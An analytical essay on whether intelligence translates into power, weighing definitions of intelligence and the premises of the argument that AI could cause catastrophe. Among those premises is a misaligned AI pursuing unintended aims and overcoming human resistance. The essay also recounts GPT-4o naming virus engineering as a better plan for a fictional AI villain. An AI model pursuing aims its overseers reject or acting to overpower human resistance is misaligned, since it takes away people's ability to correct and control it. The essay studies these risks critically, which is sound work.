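# The power of intelligence and the case for AI risk

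## Intelligence, power and the argument that connects them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, that debate about where AI might lead is at least as old as the field. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing on machine ethics, describe a common worry in that debate, that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for people to stop it from achieving its goals, which could be disastrous if those goals differed from theirs.

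That worry depends on the claim that intelligence brings power, and much of the disagreement is about that claim. Some writers think people dismiss the danger because they underestimate what intelligence can do. Others think that limits on what anyone can know and how fast anyone can build would leave even a very capable AI manageable. The two camps often use the same few words in different senses.

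### Intelligence

The standard measures of human intelligence compare people with each other. An IQ score places someone within a population, and the g factor, a statistical measure based on the correlations between test scores, describes differences between people. Neither is much help in assessing a machine that might outperform every person by orders of magnitude at one task and fail at another.

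Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went looking for something more general. They took ten definitions, most of them by psychologists, kept what these had in common, and ended with one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, a rat or a program. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with. It returns observations to the agent, together with a reward that shows how well things are going. Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

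$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

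As an invented example, suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit description and one with a 10-bit description. A specialist that earns a perfect 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1/1,024. A learner that manages 0.5 in the simple environment and fails in the other scores 1/16, or 64 times as much. Similarly, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because chess counts for little in the sum and Deep Blue scores next to nothing anywhere else. They note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

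Nobody can compute the formula's score, because no general method exists for finding K. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the verbal definition as a reasonable place to start but rejects the case for the weights, which rests on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The formula is also hard to apply to questions about power, because very short programs dominate the sum and few of them can look much like a laboratory or a parliament. Legg and Hutter allow that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

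So the formula is a poor measure of danger, and the argument relies mostly on the verbal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations by learning, predicting and choosing actions. This ability includes both academic talent and judging what a roomful of people will tolerate.

People can discuss intelligence usefully without an exact measure of it. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues that exact definitions tend to come late in a field's development. Mathematicians used numbers for a very long time before twentieth-century set theory properly defined them.

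The formula does bear on power in one respect, because V is the reward an agent can *expect*, which may differ from the reward it gets. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has settled on yes, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who has noticed no pattern might say no and live, but the sensible player was still more intelligent, since yes was the best choice given what he knew.

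### Optimization power

Another way to measure a system is to start from its results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed such a measure; Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known proponents of the argument that AI could be catastrophic. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's own preferences. Then find what share of them are at least as good as the one the system reached. Its optimization power, in bits, is

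$$\log_2 \left( \frac{1}{\text{share}} \right)$$

An outcome in the best half counts as 1 bit. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, and one in the best millionth counts as about 20. The number of bits depends on the baseline. Yudkowsky uses a random draw from the possible outcomes, while *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, uses the distribution of outcomes expected if the system did nothing or took some default action.

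Bits measure how rare a result is, and rare results can be easy to get. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a follow-up by Yudkowsky, a reader imagined a program that must print ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can print either string. Printing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is worth fewer bits and is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to a mind that spots the pattern, and would be harder than the song for a searcher trying strings at random.

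A raw count of bits also overrates any process that had vast resources. Natural selection produced the living world, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's figure, some 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. He argues that human engineers would do overwhelmingly better with the same time and number of trials. He wanted a definition that would not rate evolution as highly as an engineer, so he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and, as a first attempt at measuring it, divided the bits by the resources used.

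The economist Robin Hanson objected that the division makes little sense and that economists already have a better tool, the production function, which relates output to each of several inputs. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. If one mind gets 40 bits out of a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits out of two trillion, the ratios are equal, yet an 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, and the mind that reached it is probably better designed. Yudkowsky called his own division "handwaving" and fell back on ranking systems with the same resources, counting the one that does better as more intelligent.

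Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition of intelligence. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. That seems right, and it matters for risk. Efficiency determines how many resources an AI needs to increase its ability, but other people have to contend with its total ability. An AI that tripled its hardware to double its bits would be less efficient but harder to stop.

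### AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, put AI systems on a single scale and use the Legg–Hutter score as loose theoretical backing for it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many tasks but aren't general enough to qualify, so the first AGI would have many superhuman skills.

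A superintelligence, which the report calls ASI, is a system that far outperforms people at virtually all tasks of human interest. That rules out AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which is superhuman only at predicting the shapes of proteins. Under the report's definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must be ten or more times faster, so it does hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work in a year or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because, with good enough tools, they could build a superintelligence and let it do the job.

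An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues required a system at the top level only to outperform individual experts. Outperforming a whole research field is far harder, but people call both "superintelligence", so it helps to check which one an argument relies on. Genewein and colleagues describe even ASI that meets the higher bar as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the limits of computation still constrain it.

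### Why intelligence is not the same as power

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against the resistance of others. It is easy to define intelligence so broadly that it becomes indistinguishable from power. Commenting on Yudkowsky's measure of intelligence, Hanson wrote that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and that it was not yet clear what set intelligence apart.

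A blunter form of the objection is that if intelligence is success at achieving one's goals, then the most powerful ruler alive must be the most intelligent person alive, and Stalin must have been one of the most intelligent people in history. Few people who talk about superintelligence have that in mind. Worse, "intelligence brings power" becomes true by definition, so we can't use it to predict what a new machine will be able to do.

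If intelligence is defined more narrowly as skill with abstractions, the claim is no longer empty, but it looks doubtful. Physicists have this skill and do not run the world. A head of government is powerful mainly because millions of people accept the office as legitimate and many of them carry out its orders.

Legg and Hutter's definition avoids both problems because it covers many environments and puts every agent in the same ones. On this reading, Stalin's police and party machine are part of his environment, not part of him. To compare him with someone else, we would put both in the Kremlin with the same powers, then in a physics department, then penniless in a strange town, and see who does better on average. Stalin might do well, but he wouldn't come first merely because he had held the Kremlin. Ranking agents at equal resources, as Yudkowsky does, has much the same effect.

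Power concerns an agent's actual position in a single environment, the real world. "Greater intelligence brings greater power" then means that an agent which does better from equal starting points in many situations will also tend to gain more influence in this one. That could be false. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so intelligence is no advantage there. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly ranked games by how much cleverness helps. A clever player has no edge at fair roulette, a slight one at blackjack and a large one at chess. How much intelligence helps in the contests that decide power over the world is an empirical question.

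Evidence on that question must also measure ability separately from outcomes. XiXiDu's blog post *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012) argues that "intelligence" often explains nothing. If "magic" replaces the word in a claim that an AI would take over through superior intelligence, the post argues, the claim predicts exactly as much as before. One reader replied that the word does rule out other explanations, since saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent implies that he didn't win them through numbers, luck or better weapons. Another reader doubted this, because among sixteen equally competent generals, one can expect to win four even battles in a row by chance, and he will credit his own genius. The second reader's argument is more convincing unless there is evidence of the general's ability besides the victories it is supposed to explain.

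The argument can become circular again through the definition of "superintelligence". *From AGI to ASI* sets a bar that covers virtually all domains of human activity. If those include winning elections and wars, a superintelligence is powerful by definition, and the only remaining doubt is whether anyone can build one. That definition is acceptable, but under it an AI's results in mathematics or programming would be weak evidence that a superintelligence is close.

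### The four premises

With the terms apart, the argument for catastrophic risk comes down to four premises:

1. Abilities far above the human level are possible, and AI can reach them.
2. Greater ability brings greater influence over the world.
3. The advantage could be large enough to overcome human resistance.
4. A system with that advantage could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend and would reject.

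If all four premises hold, an AI could bring about something that people would reject and could not prevent. The premises don't establish how likely this is.

The first three premises concern power and the fourth concerns motive. Muehlhauser and Helm's version makes the same division between the AI becoming too powerful to stop and its goals differing from ours. The division follows from the definition of intelligence, which doesn't specify a goal. If we know that an agent is very intelligent, we can expect it to achieve much of what it aims at, but we know little about what its aims are. Someone who underrates intelligence is therefore mistaken about power, and correcting that mistake leaves open whether a powerful AI would want anything people would object to. Equally, a model ignoring its instructions is evidence about motive, but little evidence about whether it could prevail against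 people who tried to stop it.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because one can accept that ability always helps and still doubt that it ever helps enough. A better general has the edge in an even fight but may still lose to an army twice the size. The advantage needed depends on who is resisting and what they have to resist with, which may include capable AI systems of their own. A superintelligence that only just cleared Google DeepMind's bar would have outdone experts equipped with the technology of 2010, but the people trying to stop it would have better tools than that.

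## Why people are said to underrate intelligence

Yudkowsky thinks many people underrate intelligence because they are mistaken about what the word refers to. The premise that greater ability brings greater influence looks false to them because they can name clever acquaintances who have no influence. He made this argument in "Underestimating the power of intelligence", a section of a chapter he drafted in 2006 for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

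Yudkowsky argues that people notice how they differ from each other and overlook what they share. When they hear "intelligence", they think of Einstein, although any human being would be a better example. They then imagine a superintelligence as a greater Einstein, superb at chess or mathematics and not much else. They don't think of an AI far more persuasive than any person, or far better at long-term strategy. Yudkowsky says that replacing Einstein with a diplomatic genius like Bismarck doesn't help, because Bismarck also stands for a difference between people. He thinks this mistake leads people to overlook the good that AI might do as well as the harm.

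His short essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), on MIRI's site, describes the images he thinks the word "intelligence" calls up, such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. His evidence is what he has noticed in conversation. The 2008 chapter reports one relevant experiment, by Barrett and Keil (1996), though to make a different point. The subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they had him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree. So people seem to give a superhuman mind human limits, even when they have just read that it lacks them. Barrett and Keil didn't test whether people also underrate what such a mind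 could achieve.

### The g factor and the human range

Yudkowsky's next step concerns the g factor. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that had little to do with it. He explained this by splitting each result in two:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + s_{ij}$$

Here x is person i's score on test j, g is that person's level on the general factor, λ is how heavily the test depends on the factor, and s is everything particular to that test, including luck. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the s terms are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. For example, tests with λ values of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48.

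Since g describes only differences between people, the Wikipedia article *g factor (psychometrics)* explains that it makes no sense to say that one person's mental ability consists of g to some degree. If everyone woke up tomorrow a hundred times better at every mental task, the correlations between tests would not change, and the average IQ would still be 100 once the test-makers had adjusted their norms. Yudkowsky compares g to a measure of height differences of a few millimetres in a species of giants.

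That comparison assumes that the human range is narrow, which he defends with an argument from evolution. If a complex piece of mental machinery needed ten genes, and each gene were carried independently by half the population, only 1 person in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, would have the complete set. The working machinery would then appear too rarely for natural selection to favor it much. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has nearly all the parts, so the differences between people must be fine tuning.

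In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay collected on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a diagram. His scale of intelligence places the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left, the last two almost touching, and extends far to the right. The everyday scale runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. He argues that the two men have the same brain parts and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

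Hofstadter's objection was met with astonishment, but it deserves serious consideration. The evolutionary argument is about how similar two brains are in design, and a small difference in design can make a large difference in results. The village idiot and the mouse would both score zero at discovering general relativity, far behind Einstein. The village idiot would do about as well as Einstein at finding food in an unfamiliar country. The distances between them on a scale of intelligence depend on the tasks, so a drawing can't settle them. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which also warns about AI, uses an invented scale with chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200. The gap between the two people on that scale is more than four times the gap between the village idiot and the chimp. The FAQ says the numbers are only an illustration, but its readers and Yudkowsky's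 would come away with opposite ideas of how far apart people are.

AI is also hard to place on a single line of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that narrow AI ranks below people on this line even where it outperforms them at its own task, because people can do many more things. The line therefore mixes how well a system does something with how many things it can do.

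These objections don't refute Yudkowsky's distinction. Neither IQ nor g measures the abilities people have in common, so neither can be used to show that those abilities are weak. But Yudkowsky's own scale isn't a measurement either, and it doesn't establish how far intelligence can extend beyond the human level.

### Charm, guns and money

People often object that succeeding in life takes more than intelligence. The MIRI essay replies that they talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". This is a good reply to people who equate intelligence with academic talent, because working out what a voter fears and what to say in response also takes prediction and choice.

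Not everything in the brain is intelligence, since courage and the capacity to enjoy parties are there too. Some of what makes a person influential is outside that person's head. People respond to a candidate's height, accent and family name, and to their own sense that the candidate is one of them. A newcomer, human or machine, could understand perfectly how these things affect people and still not have them.

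Critics also doubt that a computer could read people well. They say people predict each other largely by putting themselves in the other's place, which they can do because both have the same kind of brain. Having a similar brain may be an advantage, but a system could also learn to predict people from records of how they have behaved. Persuasion experiments can test directly whether a computer reads people well, so there is no need to argue the point from the structure of the brain.

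Two other objections are that intelligence is no match for a gun and that an AI would have no money. Yudkowsky answers that guns and money are products of intelligence, so they shouldn't be treated as rivals to it. Early humans had neither. They created both, along with the other conditions under which they defeated lions and wolves.

That is right as history, but it doesn't quite meet the objection. A person can fire a gun without understanding metallurgy. Guns came from the intelligence of many people over many generations, and the people who have them now could use them against a newcomer. Someone who says that intelligence is no match for a gun usually means a contest today between a clever opponent and an armed one, and the origin of guns matters little to that contest. The MIRI essay says that money exists because people go on believing in it, so a newcomer can spend it only while people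 agree to trade. An AI could well earn money by doing useful work, but it would depend, at least at first, on people's willingness to deal with it.

The essay is stronger on failures of imagination. Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture early humans as other animals might have seen them: soft creatures whose bodies could not make steel or melt metal, and whose fingers were much too big to handle DNA. An observer would have thought it absurd that such a species could cause a nuclear explosion, wrongly assuming that no route existed because the observer couldn't see one. Yudkowsky thinks the range of what intelligence does makes this mistake more likely. People can picture a rocket to Mars, but a promise of the rocket, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for cancer from a single source sounds like a swindle, even though human intelligence produced both aeroplanes and the cure for smallpox.

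This is a fair warning against confident dismissal, but it gives no reason to think any particular route exists. The same reasoning would have applied to people who dismissed perpetual motion. The example also comes from a species that succeeded, and one needs to know why before expecting the same of a machine.

### Clever characters in films

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* makes a more recent version of the charge and blames films. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would be fatal. They write that Hollywood shows a character is brilliant by making him bad at romance, or by giving him a British accent and a large vocabulary. Films rarely show someone whose predictions come true and whose plans work. A film might well let a ten-year-old beat the chess champion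 Magnus Carlsen with moves too crazy for a professional to expect. In reality Carlsen would win, probably even if he started without one of his rooks.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Ultron, the film's AI, tries to exterminate life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it, while flying robots fight off the heroes. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a test: if much of the audience can think of a better plan, a dangerously intelligent AI would think of it too. In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, whether Ultron had more effective options. It produced a long list that included engineering a virus. They grant that GPT-4o may have found the idea on the internet, but argue that a dangerously intelligent AI could have found it there too.

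The test is useful against the complacency of proposing to defeat a superintelligence with a trick that any competent human opponent would foresee. It doesn't show that the better plan would work. GPT-4o only named a virus, which is much easier than making one. The test also justifies respect only for an opponent who is very far ahead, since, according to the supplement, a moderately stronger chess player still makes blunders that a weaker one can recognise.

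It is also unclear which way films bias people. One viewer of *Age of Ultron* might conclude that AI is stupid and can be beaten by physical force, while another might conclude that it is a godlike enemy that can lift cities.

### Ability and success among people

Yudkowsky accepts that intelligence matters in ordinary careers. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen and calls it a "solid experimental result" that scores on intelligence tests correlate with outcomes such as lifetime income. He treats only the interpretation of g as controversial. The objection is that the correlation is loose, and that the richest and most powerful people are seldom the cleverest.

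Ability can be correlated with income even if almost everyone knows a brilliant person who earns little. Suppose, for illustration, that ability and income correlate at 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. Differences in ability would then account for 9% of the variation in income. Someone two standard deviations above average in ability, or roughly in the top 2%, would have an expected income only 0.6 standard deviations above average and about a one in four chance of earning less than the median.

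To see whether a loose link among people says anything about a much larger gap, it helps to look at what a correlation is made of. If success Y rises in a straight line with ability A, then

$$r = \beta \, \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_Y}$$

where β is how much success each extra unit of ability brings, and the σ terms are how widely ability and success vary in the group. A correlation can be small because ability does little, which makes β small. It can also be small because everyone in the group has nearly the same ability, which makes σ<sub>A</sub> small.

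Suppose Yudkowsky's giants each pick several hundred apples a day, and every extra centimetre of height adds one apple. Their heights have a standard deviation of one millimetre (0.1 cm), and their daily hauls have a standard deviation of five apples, mostly because of luck and effort. The correlation between height and apples is then 1 × 0.1 / 5, or 0.02, so a study of the giants would suggest that height hardly matters. Yet a giant one metre shorter than the rest would pick a hundred fewer apples.

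That calculation assumes that the line stays straight far outside the measured range, which often isn't true. Eyesight matters a great deal to a driver until they can read the road signs, but sharper eyes add very little after that. Among drivers who all pass the eye test, sight and safety might hardly correlate, and a driver with a hawk's eyes would be no safer than the others. If intelligence works like height among the giants, we can't infer its value across a larger gap from the loose link between IQ and success. If it works like eyesight, people may already have most of the benefit. We can't use IQ studies to distinguish these cases, because an IQ score is only a rank, while σ<sub>A</sub> has to be in units that also apply to apes and machines. The correlation among people, whether weak or strong, is therefore poor evidence of how powerful a far more intelligent AI would be.

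Human careers are better evidence of how people hand out power than of what intelligence can do. If a king leaves his throne to the cleverest of his five sons, and the princes are no brighter on average than anyone else, about one subject in six will be cleverer than the heir. In a country of 30 million, that is five million people. A historian who compared only the brothers would conclude that intelligence decides who rules, but the heir was chosen over the rest of the country mainly because his father was king. Critics of the AI argument think that much of the apparent success of clever people works this way, with ability deciding only among the few already let in by birth, contacts or citizenship.

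The critics also cite the job market. Software companies compete hardest for raw ability and will hire people without a diploma, while laboratories that deal with the physical world seem to care less about ability. The critics argue that if thinking were what held science back, the laboratories would outbid the software companies. But salaries are weak evidence of how much science would gain from much better thinking, because employers pay for the extra revenue that a slightly abler recruit brings in, and universities have so many able applicants that they can pay less.

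The point about closed pools is more serious. It suggests that many positions of power would be closed to an AI however able it was, at least while the rules remained and people enforced them. But human careers don't settle how well an AI could do without those positions, or how well it could work through the people who hold them.

### The charge of overrating

Critics argue in turn that people who worry about superintelligence may overrate intelligence because of their own experience. These people tend to be good at abstract thinking, which their schools and, in many cases, their employers rewarded. It would be natural for them to conclude that this one trait drives the world, and to undervalue the patience, money and practical experience that also went into things they admire. The critics think this explains why the belief is so common in technical circles even though nobody has been able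 to test it on an actual superintelligence.

The claim that intellectuals overrate intelligence is as plausible as Yudkowsky's account of the Einstein reflex, and has about as much evidence behind it. It also covers less than its supporters suggest, because they are describing skill with symbols, which Yudkowsky agrees is too narrow an idea of intelligence. Anyone who concludes that intelligence in the broad sense is of little use has to explain the success of the human species some other way.

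People can also overrate intelligence by letting the most extreme scenario crowd out the others. Wulfsohn (2018) described doing this himself in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, a post for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He had pictured a superintelligence that would arrive suddenly, within a few decades, and hold complete power over humanity. Although he would have put the chance of this well below 50%, it dominated his thinking, and other futures felt much less real. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the same group, Heninger and Johnson (2023) likewise say that people often assume without argument that a superintelligence's power would have practically no bounds. They cite Wulfsohn in a note saying that the possibility of superintelligence probably takes up too much of their thinking.

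Yudkowsky comes close to admitting this about himself. *My Childhood Role Model* puts planet-sized brains and galactic overminds at the right-hand end of its scale, and he says he first met the idea of a "Jupiter Brain" at twelve. He concedes that filling in the scale this way is generalising from fiction, and adds that when people imagine what a superintelligence would say, the words come only from their own minds. That is a reason to be careful with any detailed story of how a superintelligence would win or lose.

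Wulfsohn's confession shows that a scenario can take up more attention than its probability warrants, but not that the probability is lower than he thought. A 20% chance of losing control of the world would be alarming and would deserve a great deal of planning, alongside plans for the other 80%.

### What a charge of bias can settle

The best case against relying on either diagnosis is in Yudkowsky's other chapter for the same book, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. It reviews experiments on how people misjudge danger and ends by warning against misusing them. It says that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble some psychological error. A critic may be right that a novel about an asteroid strike is hysterical, but estimating the probability of a real strike takes astronomy. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI. The journalist Joel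 Garreau seemed to consider a gradual rise in machine ability a more mature scenario than a sudden one, and Yudkowsky replies that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve".

The same standard applies to his own charge. If people dismiss AI because they picture a helpless professor, their reason is bad, but there may still be good reasons to dismiss it.

A charge of bias can weaken people's belief as evidence, but it doesn't make their arguments any better or worse. Suppose that 90% of programmers would believe in the supremacy of intelligence if it were true, and that flattery would lead 90% of them to believe in it if it were false. Their belief is then worthless as evidence, so someone who began at even odds should stay there rather than move towards the opposite view. If only 60% would believe it when false, their belief is still weak evidence, enough to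 move someone from even odds to a probability of 60%.

Both charges can also be true, because they concern different parts of the case for AI risk. Yudkowsky's is about people who think intelligence hardly matters outside chess and mathematics, and so reject the premise that it brings influence. The complaint about godlike AI is about people who accept that premise and then assume the advantage would overcome any resistance. Someone could easily make both mistakes at different times. To correct them, that person would have to ask, for each task, how far it is possible to exceed the best human performance.

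## How much room there is above human ability

Headroom, the distance between the best that people do and the best that is possible, depends on the task. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child can play perfectly and two perfect players always draw. Chess has a lot, as computers have shown. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and later programs beat other programs that no person could beat.

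We know the limit of skill at noughts and crosses because it is easy to work through every possible game. Nobody can do that for chess, so each stronger program shows only that there was at least that much room for improvement. Go programs followed the same pattern, but faster. The *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and that in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Later versions of AlphaGo beat the one that had beaten Lee. If the best human players had been close to perfect, programs would have stalled after catching up with them.

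Games have fixed rules, and a program can play them millions of times. Most of what people do isn't like that, so the premise that AI can far exceed human abilities needs evidence from outside games.

### Speed, numbers and quality

An AI could think as a person does, only faster. The FAQ describes an AI with Einstein's ability that is moved to a computer 200 times as powerful. If Einstein had a revolutionary idea every five years, the AI would have one about every nine days. Nick Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence, according to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog essay that defends the possibility of superintelligence. The FAQ's calculation assumes that all the extra power goes into speeding up one train of thought, and that the ideas come from thought alone.

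An AI could also outperform people if many copies of it divided up a job. Or it could think better, by noticing what people miss and choosing more promising lines to pursue.

Speed can partly make up for lower-quality thinking. A chess beginner who gets two hundred times as long for each move will play better, but will probably still lose to a master, who knows which lines are worth examining. A typical position offers about thirty moves, so a program that examined every line would need about 900 times as much computing to look ahead one more move by each side, which is more than a two-hundredfold speed-up would provide.

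### What computers add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. The simplest is the speed of input and output. A current language model can take in several books in seconds. The second is processing speed. With more computing power, a system can run one chain of reasoning faster or many chains at once. The third is memory. A digital system can work with far more information at once than a person can, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet.

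Digital minds also don't depend on particular hardware, since the same program runs on any sufficiently powerful computer. Unlike a person, who can't move to a better brain, an AI could move to a faster or more economical machine, perhaps without stopping, or spread itself over several.

Exact copying may matter most. It takes decades to produce a human expert, and the next one has to start from childhood. An operator can copy an AI's memory along with its code, so once one copy has learned a job, the operator can run as many experts at it as the hardware allows. The operator can also pause copies and restart them when there is work.

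Finally, copies can share experience. People have to put what they learn into words before anyone else can use it. Copies of the same AI can exchange recordings of everything they saw and did, and can even pool the numerical adjustments by which they learn. Genewein and colleagues warn that recordings of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from, because they don't always show what caused what.

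They also mention disadvantages of digital machines, which may use energy less efficiently than brains because analog computation could in principle need less of it. They cite N. Lawrence, who argues that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time, and that a machine without this constraint may never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI models many human abstractions anyway, though it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

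Most of the six advantages on the list concern speed and numbers. An AI could have all of them and still reason no better than a competent person. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they are most confident of this for collectives of AIs.

### A month's work by ten thousand copies

A rough formula turns copies and speed into years of expert work:

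$$\text{expert-years} = \frac{N \times s \times h}{H}$$

Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI work at ten times human speed for a month. They don't sleep, so each runs for about 730 hours. If a human expert works 2,000 hours a year, the copies do 10,000 × 10 × 730 / 2,000, or 36,500, expert-years of work.

Over a year, that comes to 438,000 expert-years of work, about the volume in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. The copies would not need to think better than an expert to do it.

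The numbers aren't far from what companies already run. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 AI agents for about 88 hours on a mathematical problem in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If every agent ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as people talk. If the agents worked at ordinary human speed, the run would amount to 440 years of work by one expert, and at ten times that speed, 4,400 years.

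These are measures of effort, which can be wasted. The formula assumes that each copy is as good as an expert at every part of the job. If no copy can find the key idea, having 10,000 of them doesn't help. Copies of one system also tend to share blind spots, so they may all try the same approach and miss the same thing.

The work also has to be divisible among the copies. If a tenth of a job consists of steps that each depend on the one before, 10,000 copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one copy could. The copies also have to keep each other informed, and OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on that one problem. The formula leaves out time spent waiting for experiments, which matters far more in medicine than in pure mathematics.

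Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a budget that pays for ten copies of an AI system today would pay for about 10,000 in five years, and a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten. They caution that more advanced systems may need much more computing, which would reduce the saving.

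### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for headroom, because a proof is either valid or not and many problems have defeated the best people for generations. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a test of research-level problems called FrontierMath, whose hardest part is Tier 4. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4's 50 problems when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

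The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI (2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant about 9% on the rest, so the corrections explain little of the rise. But a test that a model has nearly completed can't show how much further the model could go, so unsolved problems are more informative.

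OpenAI's 10,000 agents were working on one of these. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with its speed rising to infinity in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that such a flow can break down. Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that, if the proof held up, it was by a significant margin the most important one an AI model had produced.

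The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Passing that check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but only for the proof in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

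The result also covers only a fluid pushed by an outside force. Clay's official statement of the problem allows this, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. On 11 September the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but it has not yet finished its own review. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic claimed a breakdown with no outside force, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check the claim.

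In October, OpenAI released 722 maths manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the others could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI then announced that it had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. On 10 November, five outside physicists said that they were satisfied but did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

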